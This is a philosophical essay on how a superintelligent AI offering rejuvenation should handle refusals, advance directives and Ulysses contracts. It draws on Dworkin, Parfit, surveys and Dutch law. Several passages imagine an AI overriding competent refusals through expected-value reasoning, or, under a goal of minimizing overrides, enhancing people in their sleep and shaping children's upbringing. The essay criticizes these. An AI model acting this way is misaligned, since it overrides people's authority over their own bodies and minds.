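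Mei expects to stay competent but knows how persuasive the AI is, so she tells it, "If I come to want it after talking to you, ignore me." This is a Ulysses contract, an instruction to disregard one's own later wishes. It is named for Homer's Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens' song and had his sailors tie him to the mast, with orders not to untie him however much he begged. Unlike Ruth's directive, Mei's contract would require the AI to ignore a competent adult's current wishes.

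Samuel is 70 and wants rejuvenation, but not until he is 85, because he would like to grow old with his wife first. When his mother had dementia, she became suspicious and fought off her doctors. He tells the AI, "If decline makes me refuse, enhance me anyway." His instruction is both an advance directive and a Ulysses contract. It is the only one of the three that would have the AI do something to an unwilling person's body.

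### Margo

Philosophers have debated such instructions mostly through the case of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met when he was a medical student. According to Carter's *Advance Directives* (2022), Margo painted the same picture every day, seemed to read her mystery novel in random order and could not remember people's names. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin asked what doctors should do if Margo had signed a directive, while competent, refusing lifesaving treatment if she developed dementia.

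Dworkin thought Margo's caregivers should follow her directive and let her die. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he argues that we should respect people's choices because this lets them shape their lives by their own values. He rejects the explanation that people know their own interests best, since we let people smoke even when they think they shouldn't. Margo can no longer shape her life by her values, so he thinks her present wishes lack this kind of authority, but the directive she wrote when she could do so still has it. He calls this precedent autonomy.

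Dworkin imagines a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. If he begs while he is competent, Dworkin thinks the doctors should give him the blood, because he has made a new decision. If he begs because an accident has deranged him, they should withhold it. Later regret doesn't explain the difference, since Dworkin would give the competent man the blood even if everyone knew that he would be appalled the next day.

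Dworkin also denied that following the directive would be bad for Margo. He distinguished experiential interests, in having enjoyable experiences, from critical interests, in having one's life go the way one thinks a good life should. Preserving a sailor's wooden boat can serve his critical interests even after he is dead. Margo's pleasure in painting is an experiential interest, and her wish not to end her life in dementia was a critical one. Dworkin thought she still had that critical interest after forgetting it, and that it mattered more than her pleasure.

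The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed. She argued that a decision made today can affect only the patient's present and future, so doctors should attend to the patient's current interests. *Dworkin on Dementia* (Dresser, 1995) concludes that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive that would hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life. Dresser's *Advance Care Planning* adds that people are poor at predicting what life with dementia will be like.

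In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Agnieszka Jaworska takes a position between theirs. She argues that whether to give priority to the preferences a patient held before dementia or to her current ones depends on whether the patient can still value things, not just want them. As Carter summarizes it, a person who values something thinks she is right to do so, bases some of her self-respect on it, and cares about it even apart from what she will experience. A patient may be too confused to arrange a visit to her family but still hold that her family matters. Jaworska thinks others should help the patient act on that value, and that it can outweigh the directive.

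Carter goes further and would overrule the directive whenever a painless treatment could save someone like Margo, because she thinks Margo's present preferences are authentically her own. She admits that a defender of Dworkin could compare dementia to a hallucinogenic drug, which can also make people express values that aren't really theirs.

Suppose Ruth develops dementia at 87 and spends contented days in her garden. Dworkin would have the AI honor her earlier directive refusing rejuvenation. Dresser would give weight to her pleasure in the garden, which rejuvenation could extend for centuries. Jaworska would have the AI find out whether Ruth still values anything that a longer life would serve, such as her grandson's company.

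Unlike Margo's treatment, rejuvenation would presumably cure the dementia. Ruth would again be the woman who wrote the directive, and she would be appalled, just as the deranged Witness would be if he recovered after a transfusion. This makes Dworkin's argument stronger for Ruth than for Margo. Jaworska argues in her Stanford entry that survival should outweigh an earlier wish to die, partly because a period of senility can do only limited damage to the story of an otherwise successful life. Nine more centuries would change the story of Ruth's life much more.

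*Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* rejects precedent autonomy and argues that respecting a person's autonomy requires honoring only the desires she still has. Ruth's directive would then lose its force as soon as dementia erased her belief about how long a life should be, leaving her no control over the situation she meant it to control.

The AI might avoid this dispute by repairing Ruth's mind without rejuvenating the rest of her body, and then asking her. When she writes the directive, it should ask whether she would allow that. It should also be careful about which documents it treats as refusals. Dworkin held that precedent autonomy requires an actual decision that considered the patient's circumstances. A man who refused a ventilator in a living will signed in 2010 has not refused rejuvenation, even if refusing it would fit his character.

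### A refusal from 200 years ago

Dresser also objected that if dementia destroys nearly all the psychological links between the woman in the nursing home and the woman who signed the directive, they may be two different people. Enforcing the directive would then let one person control another's life. *Descendants and Advance Directives* reports that Allen Buchanan called this "the slavery argument" and that David DeGrazia called it "the someone-else problem".

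Buchanan replied to it in *Advance directives and the personal identity problem* (1988). He argued that dementia this severe also destroys some of the abilities a person must have, so no new person exists whose wishes could compete with the directive. He and Brock later proposed that the earlier person has something like a property right over the nonperson she becomes, similar to the one she has over her corpse. It is hard to accept that anyone could have such a right over a conscious woman who enjoys painting.

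Buchanan's reply doesn't cover people who remain competent but change greatly over a very long life. Suppose Mei refused greater intelligence at 40 but not rejuvenation, which she accepts. At 240 she still has her ordinary mind, but she barely remembers the refusal.

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, defends a view of identity on which this matters. He compares people to nations, whose survival consists in links between one period and the next and can be a matter of degree. In a person, the important links are psychological, such as memories, intentions and character traits. Connectedness is the number and strength of the direct links between two times in a life. Continuity requires only an overlapping chain of them. As a rough illustration, suppose Mei keeps 98 percent of her links to the woman who refused from each year to the next. After 10 years she has about 82 percent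 of them, after 40 years about 45 percent, and after 200 years

0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.8 percent.

The chain never breaks, so she is continuous with the woman who refused, but they are hardly connected.

Parfit imagines a nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks, because he regards his ideals as essential to who he is. In middle age he loses them and asks for her consent. Parfit thinks she might reasonably feel that she made her promise to the young man she married, and that her cynical husband can't release her from it.

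By the same reasoning, the AI could conclude that it owes its promise to the Mei of 200 years ago and that the present Mei can't release it. But Parfit also says it is plausible that a person's promise binds only his present self, which suggests that Mei at 240 isn't bound by the younger Mei's decision. The promise also concerns Mei's own mind. If she is now a different self, the younger Mei was deciding what could happen to someone else's mind, which she had no right to do. If she is the same self, she can release the AI, since Parfit says most of us believe that a person in sound mind can always waive a commitment made to him. On either view, Mei can now accept the enhancement.

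The 1989 article *Parfit and the Russians* argues that living by Parfit's view of personal identity might be far harder than he allows. Applying his view to refusals would create one such difficulty. Parfit says that we can choose when to speak of a new self, just as we can choose when to say that medieval England ended. An AI that could make this choice could cancel any refusal by declaring that the person who made it no longer exists.

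The age of Mei's refusal is therefore a good reason to ask her again but not a reason to ignore it. If she says no at 240, the AI has a new refusal to honor. If she is in a coma and can't answer, the AI can conclude at most that the old refusal has expired, which would leave it without an answer from her and so without her consent.

### Self-binding in psychiatry and Dutch law

Psychiatrists already use Ulysses contracts, usually called self-binding directives. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that they let people consent in advance to involuntary admission and treatment during a future mental health crisis, and that people can't revoke them in the circumstances they wrote them for. Dutch law has provided for them since 2008, according to van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues' *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023).

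*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a survey of people on the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. The survey asked whether an advance care plan should apply even if the person no longer agrees with it during an episode of illness. Of 932 people with bipolar disorder, 719 (77 percent) thought this was definitely or probably a good idea, 120 were undecided and 90 were against it. The researchers studied 565 written explanations, in which 411 of 463 supporters (89 percent) said that illness distorts their thinking, and 26 of 65 opponents said that their thinking when unwell was still valid.

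The survey probably overstates support. Only 5.6 percent of the 20,134 people on the list completed it or a parallel questionnaire for carers, and the question began with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea. But about a third of those who explained their answers had been detained under mental health law, which means many of them knew what they were agreeing to.

The supporters' reasons for self-binding apply more to Samuel than to Mei. People with bipolar disorder typically recover between episodes and can compare how they think when ill and when well. Samuel's dementia would also be temporary if rejuvenation cured it, and he could then say whether the AI had done what he wanted. If he approved, he would be judging by the values he had when he gave the instruction. Mei's contract would apply when she was well, so the supporters' main reason would not apply to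 her.

*Mutatis mutandis on euthanasia and advanced dementia in the Netherlands* describes how a geriatrician in The Hague ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia in 2016. The woman had earlier requested euthanasia in writing in case she developed advanced dementia and entered a nursing home. According to the Catholic weekly The Tablet (2020), she resisted the procedure, and a doctor put a sedative in her coffee before giving her the fatal drugs. DutchNews' *Supreme Court clears euthanasia doctor of murdering severe dementia patient* (2020) reports that prosecutors accused the doctor of murder because they thought the doctor should have done more to find out whether the patient wanted to go through with it.

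A district court found the doctor had acted with due care, and the Supreme Court upheld that finding in April 2020. The Dutch Supreme Court's *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* (2020) sets out the conditions for granting such a request. The request must specifically ask for euthanasia in the event that advanced dementia leaves the patient unable to express her will. She must also be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, and the doctor should consult two independent physicians. Even then, the patient's behavior can rule out euthanasia if it shows she is not in the condition her request described. According to The Tablet, Cardinal Willem Eijk objected that the ruling leaves doctors to interpret the requests themselves and makes them less certain what to do. Medical Xpress (2020) reports fewer than 20 such cases between 2002 and the doctor's trial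 in 2019.

Dutch law also requires suffering, so a written request is never enough. A doctor could not have relied on one to end Margo's life, because she was happy. An AI that followed the same approach would enhance Samuel only if his instruction clearly described his situation and the treatment would also benefit him now, which it presumably would. The AI should also agree with him in advance on how it may respond if he resists. He might accept a sedative hidden in his coffee but not physical restraint, or the reverse. If he has authorized neither, the AI should assume he has agreed only to gentle persuasion.

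### Four rules

An AI could follow one of four rules when a person's wishes conflict over time. It could obey her latest competent wish, obey her original wish, let instructions lapse unless she renews them at fixed intervals, or let her revoke an instruction only after a delay. The table shows how each rule would handle the three instructions.

| Rule | Ruth: "Never enhance me, even if I lose capacity" | Mei: "If I come to want it after talking to you, ignore me" | Samuel: "If decline makes me refuse, enhance me anyway" |
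|---|---|---|---|
| Latest competent wish | Leaves her alone, unless it mistakes a confused yes for a competent one | Enhances her once it has persuaded her | Enhances him, unless he refuses while still competent |
| Original wish | Leaves her alone, even if she changes her mind while lucid | Leaves her alone permanently | Enhances him, even if he competently changes his mind |
| Periodic renewal | Drops the instruction once she is too ill to renew it | Drops the instruction if she misses a renewal | Drops the instruction once he is too ill to renew it |
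| Revocation after a delay | Leaves her alone, but she may die waiting if she changes her mind | Enhances her if she still wants it after the delay | May enhance him during the delay, despite a competent refusal |

Dworkin's treatment of the Jehovah's Witness amounts to obeying the latest competent wish. That rule works well for Ruth while it is clear whether she is competent. But in early dementia she might say on some afternoons that being young again sounds lovely, and an AI that wants her to live has a motive to find her competent on those afternoons. Dworkin has a partial answer. He thinks autonomy requires the ability to give structure to a continuing life. Someone who wants different things each time she is lucid lacks that ability, so Ruth's occasional yes would not cancel her directive.

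Samuel has the opposite problem. If he becomes suspicious while he still has capacity, his refusal cancels his instruction before it can take effect. Gergel and colleagues say the main worry about self-binding directives is how doctors who intervene early can be sure that a person has lost capacity. A strict test of incapacity would protect Samuel from an AI that intervened too soon, but it would also make the AI more likely to accept the suspicious refusal he wanted it to ignore.

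For Mei, the latest-wish rule fails because it accepts the kind of yes she warned the AI about. She could argue that a wish should count only if she arrived at it in the right way. *The problem of value change* discusses a similar argument by Karin Jongsma, who thinks others need not respect values changed by dementia, because the patient didn't choose the change. The paper criticizes Jongsma's claim that how values change matters when deciding which to respect. Mei's case somewhat supports Jongsma's claim, since it seems to matter whether Mei changed her mind by thinking or because the AI planned every conversation she had. But Mei would probably feel that she had been thinking in both cases, and she may have been.

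The original-wish rule would protect Mei from the AI's persuasion, but it would also stop her from acting on a change of mind that had any other cause. If she wanted greater intelligence at 240 because she had spent a century failing to prove a theorem, the AI would have to refuse her because of something she said at 40. The rule would be even worse for Samuel. If he decided at 80, with a clear mind, that he would rather die of old age, the AI would rejuvenate him by force. It is also hard to say which wish is the original one, since Mei dreamed at 15 of being a great mathematician, and few people would say that dream should settle the matter.

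Periodic renewal prevents a 200-year-old refusal from binding someone who has forgotten it. But Ruth and Samuel can't renew their instructions after losing capacity, which is when they need them. The AI could fix this by stopping the clock when capacity is lost. Mei's problem is that she would have to renew hers many times. If she renewed it every ten years and had a 5 percent chance of missing each date, the chance that it would still be in force after 200 years would be

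0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 percent.

If she misses a renewal date, the AI should therefore be allowed only to ask her again. Each renewal would also give the AI another chance to influence her, unless someone else asked the question.

A delay suits Mei best, and it could be the same year of silence that would make her consent more reliable. This wouldn't fully honor her contract, because she asked the AI to ignore her rather than wait. But it gives her some protection from persuasion without letting her 40-year-old self control her for centuries. She could choose a longer delay when she makes the contract, although 100 years would come close to the original-wish rule.

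A delay is dangerous for Samuel if it applies to refusals, because the AI could still enhance him during the year after he competently withdrew his instruction. So his withdrawal of consent should take effect at once. Only a change from refusing to accepting should have to wait, and in Ruth's case only for a few days.

An immediate right to withdraw still leaves Samuel exposed to early suspicion. If the AI can see that he will probably start to mistrust doctors within a year, it can warn him while he still trusts them. He could then have the treatment at 79 instead of 85 and lose six years of growing old with his wife, or keep to his plan and risk refusing the treatment.

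## Refusing life extension and dying of old age

Mei can refuse greater intelligence today and accept it next year, but if the AI honors Ruth's refusal, she will die of old age, which it could prevent using almost no resources. The AI should find out why she refuses before it lets her die. Ruth thinks that a life should end and that hers is near its proper length. Other 84-year-olds would give other reasons, and the AI could answer some of them with facts.

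| Reason for refusing | What the AI could change or explain | What it could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of frailty | Rejuvenation removes the frailty | Nothing, once she believes this |
| Fear of boredom | She could try a longer life and stop later | Whether centuries would bore her in particular |
| A complete life | She could take up new projects | Whether more projects would make her life better |
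| Religion | What her own tradition teaches about medicine | Whether God has set a time for her to die |
| Fairness to the young | Whether her staying would cost them anything | Whether older people should make way regardless |

People can have several of these reasons without knowing which one motivates them. A woman who says her life is complete may mostly dread a nursing home, and might change her mind if she believed she would never need one.

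### What people say about living to 120

Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013) reports a telephone survey of 2,012 American adults. When asked whether they would want treatments that slowed aging and let people live to at least 120, 56 percent said no and 38 percent said yes, although 68 percent thought most other people would say yes. Before mentioning life extension, interviewers had also asked how long people would like to live, and the median answer was 90. Pew deliberately did not specify how healthy people would be at 120, so some who said no may have pictured decades of frailty.

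In *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016) added good health to the question. They asked 1,000 people online whether they would want to live to 85, 120 or 150, or indefinitely. When only the mind or only the body stayed young, 65 percent chose 85. When both stayed young, 797 people chose 120 or more, and 42 percent of the whole sample chose to live indefinitely. About 70 percent of those who had chosen 85 changed their answer.

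The same people answered under each condition, so a difference between samples can't explain the change. But guaranteed health made much less difference when Donner and colleagues repeated the survey with 1,500 other people, of whom 74 percent wanted to live to at least 120 if their health was guaranteed and 57 percent if it wasn't.

People in Singapore answered very differently. Rosenthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Life aspirations, risk-benefit perceptions, and public acceptance of candidate gerotherapeutic medications*, analyzed a door-to-door survey that asked 2,003 adults how long they would want to live if they could keep their "optimal physical and mental health forever". About 65 percent chose between 60 and 90 years, and only about 8 percent chose more than 120. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that culture may explain the contrast with Donner's Americans. The answer options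 may also explain some of it. Donner offered nothing between 85 and 120, so an American who wanted to reach 100 had to pick a number too low or too high.

An AI that offered rejuvenation to everyone should therefore expect many people to refuse even if it promised them good health. The surveys can't show how firm those refusals would be, because the respondents had nothing at stake and some may not have believed in perfect health at 120. Rosenthal and colleagues found no clear relation between age and the lifespan people wanted, which doesn't support the idea that people want more time as they get older.

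### Whether centuries would be boring

The philosopher Bernard Williams based a famous argument on a play by Karel Čapek. *Immortality and Boredom* (Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, 2014) retells the play, in which Elina Makropulos is more than 300 years old because her father, a court physician, tested an elixir of life on her. She has become bored, cold and indifferent to everything. She refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

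Williams distinguished two kinds of desire. A person has conditional desires only on the assumption that she will go on living, as when someone who would rather be dead still wants medicine for her pain. Categorical desires, such as wanting to finish a novel, give her a reason to go on living. Williams thought that a person with a settled character can have only so many categorical desires and will eventually use them up. Her character could change enough to give her new ones, but he doubted that she would still be the same person.

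Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin think 300 years is far too short for everyone to run out of reasons to live. Some pleasures are self-exhausting, meaning that having them once is enough, but others, such as music, sex and good food, are repeatable. They quote Corliss Lamont, who had been drinking water for 62 years and still loved it. People also have projects that concern the world more than themselves, such as curing diseases or understanding physics. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin suspect that Williams's followers picture life as a library with a fixed number of books, but people keep writing new ones.

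Their reply is persuasive about pleasures, friendship and art, but less so about curing diseases, since a superintelligence would probably cure them before Ruth could help. They also quote Connie Rosati's observation that some people find almost everything interesting, while others have narrow interests and bore easily. So whether a very long life becomes tedious depends on the person, and an AI that knew Ruth well could tell her which kind of person she is.

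Even if Ruth correctly predicted that she would eventually get bored, that would give her little reason to die at 84. Elina had about three centuries before she stopped taking her elixir. The New Statesman's *Is the quest for immortality worse than death* (2019) contrasts that elixir, which she could stop taking, with an imaginary one that was irreversible and made suicide impossible. Boredom would be a strong reason to refuse the imaginary one, but it gives someone like Elina a reason to stop only once she is bored.

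### Emanuel's case for 75

In his 2014 essay *Why I Hope to Die at 75*, the oncologist and medical ethicist Ezekiel Emanuel wrote that after that age he would refuse all medical interventions, including vaccines and antibiotics, except treatment that relieves pain or disability. According to Advisory Board (2023), he was still likely to hold to this nine years later. He intends to die of whatever comes first and has no plan to kill himself.

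His main reason is that "living too long is also a loss" if it leaves a person faltering. Rejuvenation would remove this reason, along with the burden of caring for frail parents, which dwkcommentaries' *Why I Do Not Hope To Die at 75* (2014) lists among his concerns. MIT Technology Review's *A doctor and medical ethicist argues life after 75 is not worth* also quotes him asking "whether our consumption is worth our contribution". Since a superintelligence would do most of the contributing and could easily feed everyone, few people of any age could pass that test.

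Two of his reasons would still apply. He thinks children need to escape from the shadow of living parents, and a parent who lived for centuries could keep them in it for much longer. He also expects that by 75 he will have seen his grandchildren born and pursued his life's projects, so his death then "will not be a tragedy", as quoted in The Billfold's *Life and Health at 75* (2014).

Ruth's reason resembles this last one. The AI could point out that she would be free to start again at 25 with a new career and new friends. Ruth can accept this, even admit to some status quo bias, and still refuse. She thinks her life is better in its present shape than with nine centuries added, and learning more about those centuries need not change her mind.

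People who refuse life extension for the sake of the young may be mistaken about the facts, because the AI is assumed to be able to extend lives without harming anyone else. It could tell them that their deaths would free no resources anyone needs. But their children might not welcome having to compete with them for attention and influence. The bioethicist John Harris would prefer limiting births to limiting lifespans if the world became overcrowded. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes an unpublished survey of 198 Britons who chose between possible future populations. Sixty-nine percent preferred 2 million people living 100 years to 64 million living 75. Only 52 percent still chose the smaller population when its members would live 200 years, so many people seem to think that at some point longer lives matter less than new ones.

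Pew Research Center found that belief in God and attendance at religious services had little or no relation to people's views on life extension. An AI therefore shouldn't guess someone's answer from her religion, though the finding doesn't show that religious refusals are rare or shallow. If a believer thinks God has set the time of her death, the AI could ask why she accepts antibiotics. She may have an answer, but her refusal stands even if she doesn't, just as a Jehovah's Witness can refuse a blood transfusion without being able to defend every detail of her faith.

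### Death ends every later choice

An AI could accept Ruth's view of a complete life and still argue for rejuvenating her, because she could choose to die later but could never change her mind once dead. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its option value, which could be enormous for someone who may have 900 years ahead of her.

Suppose each year that Ruth lives willingly is worth 1 point to her, each year she lives unwillingly costs 1 point, and death is worth 0. The AI thinks there is a 2 percent chance that she will have come to want her new life by the end of any given decade. Keeping her alive for ten years then costs her 10 points, and the chance that she changes her mind is worth

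0.02 × 890 = 17.8 points.

The AI therefore rejuvenates her, although it is 98 percent sure that she will still want to die ten years later. When she says so, it repeats the calculation, and the result barely changes because 0.02 × 880 is 17.6. It would keep doing this until she had lived another 390 years. If it did the same to many people like Ruth, about 45 percent would refuse in all 39 decades, since 0.98³⁹ ≈ 0.45.

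A sensible AI would learn from each refusal. Suppose it starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that Ruth is the sort of person who could change her mind, and that such people have a 20 percent chance of doing so in each decade. The chance that she changes her mind in the first decade is again 2 percent, but the chance for the next decade falls every time she refuses. After 30 years it is about 1.1 percent, and the AI lets her die.

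| Chance that she changes her mind | Years on offer | How long the AI keeps her if she never does |
|---|---|---|
| 2% in every decade | 900 | 390 years |
| 2% at first, lower after each refusal | 900 | 30 years |
| 2% at first, lower after each refusal | 1 million | 350 years |

So the argument need not postpone her death forever. But the better the life on offer, the longer the AI will keep alive someone who doesn't want it. If the offer is a million years of life, a one-in-100,000 chance is enough to justify another decade, and no one could reliably estimate a chance that small.

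The result also depends on how bad an unwilling year is. If Ruth loses 2 points per unwilling year instead of 1, she loses 20 in the first decade, more than the 17.8 she stands to gain, and the AI leaves her alone. The AI can't settle the number of points per year just by predicting how she would feel.

The argument's promise that Ruth can die later raises a deeper problem, because at every later date the same reasoning favors waiting a little longer. The AI can promise to let her die later only if some rule makes it honor a refusal despite the calculation, and such a rule could have protected her refusal at 84.

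A defender could answer that Ruth will know more in ten years, because she will have tried the life she is turning down. This is a good reason for her to accept a trial, and the AI should tell her so. But whether to live ten more years in case she changes her mind is a decision about her own life. If she understands the odds and declines, she has already considered the value of keeping the choice open, and an AI that extends her life anyway is only overruling her estimate of that value.

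### Having to choose death

Being able to choose death later can also harm people. In *Against the Right to Die* (1992), Velleman assumes that patients never choose wrongly, but still worries that euthanasia would leave them needing to justify staying alive. Having an option can harm someone even if he chooses well. A night cashier, for example, is safer if he can't open the safe, because robbers then have no reason to threaten him. Sick people often depend on company and respect, and may fear losing both if they can't explain why they want to live. A patient could therefore be right to choose death once he has the option, even though he would have been best off without it.

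Once rejuvenation is offered, Ruth already has to justify dying, and an override would make that much harder. She would have to ask to die while she had the healthy body of a 25-year-old and nearly everyone she knew was planning for the next century. Velleman thought families would not need to say anything, because patients would assume what their families felt. Ruth could assume that her grandson would be heartbroken, and she might go on living to spare him. The AI could then record that she had changed her mind, and its 2 percent would include people who had only given up asking.

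The blog Philosophy, et cetera (2009) points out that the harm Velleman describes comes largely from other people responding unreasonably. The AI could reduce that harm by telling Ruth's family that her refusal is informed and that she owes them no defense of it. This would spare her some arguments, but her grandson's grief is not unreasonable, and no explanation would make it go away.

### Refusing treatment, letting die and helping someone die

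Velleman worried about euthanasia but accepted the right to refuse treatment. He recognized that refusing can also end a patient's life and that having the option may harm some patients in the same way. But he thought that people have a right not to be drugged or punctured against their will, and that society has to tolerate the harm that comes with protecting that right. Ruth's refusal falls under this right. The AI can honor it without committing itself to helping anyone die, because it only has to leave her body alone.

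Emanuel would refuse even antibiotics, but Live Science's *'I Hope to Die at 75'* reports that he strongly opposes legalizing euthanasia and assisted suicide. *The Mortal Code Paradox* (Hanebutt, 2014) notes that Harris and the *Guardian* writer Michele Hanson questioned whether these positions are consistent. Consistent or not, many people share them, and for those people the promise that they could still end a longer life is partly empty. If the AI rejuvenated Emanuel, he could not die by refusing treatment until he had spent decades growing old again.

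Harris argues that saving a life is the same as delaying a death, so a duty to save lives is also a duty to extend them indefinitely. If he is right, an AI that let Ruth die would be failing to save her, just as if it had let her drown. But doctors also have a duty to save lives, and Bob's surgeon still may not force a feeding tube on him. Harris's argument shows that the AI ought to offer Ruth rejuvenation as urgently as a cure for cancer, but not that its duty to save her continues after a competent refusal.

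Letting a drowning woman die when she wants to be rescued could be as bad as killing her. Ruth does not want to be rescued, so letting her die would at worst be like killing her at her own request, as in voluntary euthanasia. People who accept voluntary euthanasia would then have no objection to letting her die, and people who reject it usually think, as Emanuel does, that refusing treatment is different.

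Dying of old age also involves a series of medical decisions, because the actual cause of death is something like pneumonia, heart failure or a fall. If the AI cured each illness as it came, it might keep Ruth alive for decades without ever giving her the treatment she refused. Medicine-Opera's *Ezekiel Emanuel and the Purpose of Medicine* (2014) quotes a passage in which Emanuel calls antibiotics hard to refuse because they are cheap and effective, but refuses them because death from an infection is usually quick. While Ruth is well, the AI should ask her which treatments she wants. She might accept antibiotics and pain relief but not a new heart. If she hasn't said, the AI should treat her pneumonia, because she refused only rejuvenation.

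### Three compromises

The AI could look for a policy that keeps Ruth's options open without overriding her.

The AI could repeat the offer. A person who refuses at 84 may feel differently at 86 when she is short of breath, and asking again is a small imposition. But if the AI asks every week, she may agree only because she is worn down. Once a year would be often enough, with one more offer when she is close to death, unless she has asked not to hear it again. Fear could distort her last answer, but if she says yes and regrets it, she can stop later, provided the AI lets her. Nobody can correct a mistaken refusal after she dies. This is a reason to accept her agreement even if she is frightened, as long as she is still competent, but it does not justify ignoring a refusal she makes calmly.

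The superintelligence could also suspend a dying person, by deep cooling or some other means, and revive her later. This would help people who had never answered, such as a man of 84 who did not open the letter, and people who had accepted rejuvenation but were dying in the few days before their consent took effect. Neither group has refused, so suspension would keep both revival and death possible for them.

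Suspension would be a poor compromise for Ruth, who has refused life extension. She could not change her mind while suspended, so the AI would have to revive her to ask again. If it did this every century, she would face death over and over. If it never revived her, suspension would help her no more than burial, and her family might spend their lives waiting for her. The AI should therefore suspend her only if she agrees to it.

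A single extension would interfere with Ruth less. The AI could keep her body at age 84 for ten years and then let her go on aging. By the earlier figures, if it imposed this on 100 people like her, 98 would live ten years they didn't want so that two could change their minds. The result would be a net gain, since the two would gain 1,780 points and the group would lose 1,000. But ten more years at 84 would teach Ruth little about the long, youthful life she is refusing, and gaining new knowledge was the best reason for making her wait.

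The same extension has advantages as an offer. She could take ten years to watch her grandson grow up and then decide whether to take ten more. Because she would still have an 84-year-old's body, she could stop extending her life without asking anyone to help her die or spending sixty years growing old again.

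## Writing respect for refusal into an AI's goals

Extending Ruth's life ten years at a time is safe for her only if the AI stops when she tells it to. Its designers could build that in by making each override of a refusal count against the good it does, by forbidding overrides outright, or by giving the AI the goal of making them as rare as possible. They could also have the AI respect a boundary around each person, or follow whatever rule people choose for themselves. These designs treat Ruth, Daniel and Mei differently.

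| Design | Ruth | Daniel | Mei |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cost for each override | The AI rejuvenates her if the benefit exceeds the cost | It leaves him alone, because the benefit is small | It depends on how much she would gain |
| A ban on overrides | It lets her die | It tells him the truth and accepts his answer | It leaves her alone |
| A goal of minimizing overrides | It leaves her alone unless rejuvenating her would prevent more overrides | It has a reason to talk him into a yes | It may enhance her to protect two other people |
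| A boundary around each person | It lets her die if the boundary limits its acts, but may save her if its goal is to preserve the boundary | It gives him information but no treatment | It leaves her body and brain alone but may argue with her |
| A rule each person chooses | It follows the rule she chose | It corrects or treats him only as far as he has authorized | It ignores or delays acting on a later yes, if she asked for that |

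### A cost for each override

Suppose the AI subtracts 300 points for each refusal it overrides. Rejuvenation is worth 900 points to Ruth, greater intelligence is worth 200 to Mei, and a better memory is worth 5 to Daniel. The AI then rejuvenates Ruth and leaves the other two alone. A fixed penalty protects Daniel's refusal best, although it rests on a mistake, and Ruth's worst, although she has thought about hers for decades.

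Designers could make the penalty for overriding a refusal depend on how well considered the refusal is and how much it matters to the person. If the penalty were 1,000 points for Ruth and 1 point for Daniel, the AI would enhance Daniel while he was still objecting, but it would not override Ruth's refusal until it could offer her 2,000 years.

Making the penalty infinite doesn't work either, because the AI can never be certain what someone has refused. If there were a one-in-a-billion chance that Ruth had meant to refuse antibiotics too, the expected penalty for giving them to her would still be infinite. With that rule, the AI could hardly help anyone. It needs a cutoff, such as acting only when it is 99.9 percent sure that a person has not refused. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith pointed out in 2006 that several acts can each pass such a cutoff while the combination fails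 it. An AI that treated a billion people at exactly 99.9 percent confidence would override about a million refusals. It could reduce that number by demanding more certainty before irreversible changes and by asking whenever it was unsure.

Anthropic has to choose between weighing and firm rules for its AI model, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues 2026), which describes the values the company wants Claude to have, generally favors good judgment over rules. But it says rules make most sense when mistakes would be very serious, when judgment may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of firm commitments would give people a reason to manipulate the AI. Enhancing Mei is irreversible, so a mistake would be serious. We are assuming that the AI's judgment is reliable, but the worry about manipulation remains. If Mei's employer wanted her enhanced, he could try to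 convince a weighing AI that the benefit outweighed the harm, whereas under a ban the size of the benefit would be irrelevant.

### Forbidding overrides and minimizing them

A ban on overriding people and a goal of minimizing overrides usually lead to the same actions, but the philosopher Robert Nozick explained in 1974 how they can conflict. He contrasted "side constraints", which limit one's own acts, with a "utilitarianism of rights", which would have people violate one right if that prevented more violations overall.

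Suppose a badly built machine is about to enhance two people who have refused. Mei has also refused, but only she, if enhanced, could find the flaw in the machine's code in time. An AI that aims to minimize the number of overridden refusals would enhance Mei, because that overrides one refusal instead of two. An AI that may not override any refusal would leave her alone, though it could do anything else permissible to stop the machine.

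This can look irrational. Samuel Scheffler asked in 1982 why, if an act is so bad, it should be wrong to commit it once to prevent several more like it. The answer depends on why refusals matter. If an override is simply a bad event, like a flood, two are worse than one and the AI should enhance Mei. But if the decision about Mei's mind belongs to Mei, a threat to other people's minds does not give the AI the right to make it. Likewise, a man may not break into a neighbor's house to prevent two other burglaries.

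Under the ban, two people lose the minds they wanted to keep. If the machine threatened a million people, many defenders of limits would make an exception. That exception is riskier for an AI than for a person, because an AI that deals with billions of people would often face threats to large numbers of them, and it would decide for itself when the exception applied. A superintelligence would rarely need to enhance Mei to stop the machine, so if it believed it had no alternative, it would more often be wrong than right.

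The goal of minimizing overrides also gives the AI a reason to prevent refusals, because it can't override a refusal that nobody has made. It could enhance people in their sleep before anyone mentioned enhancement to them. It could arrange children's upbringing so that none of them grew up to think like Mei. The designers could count these as overrides too, but they would need to anticipate every such method, while the AI would have a motive to find the ones they missed.

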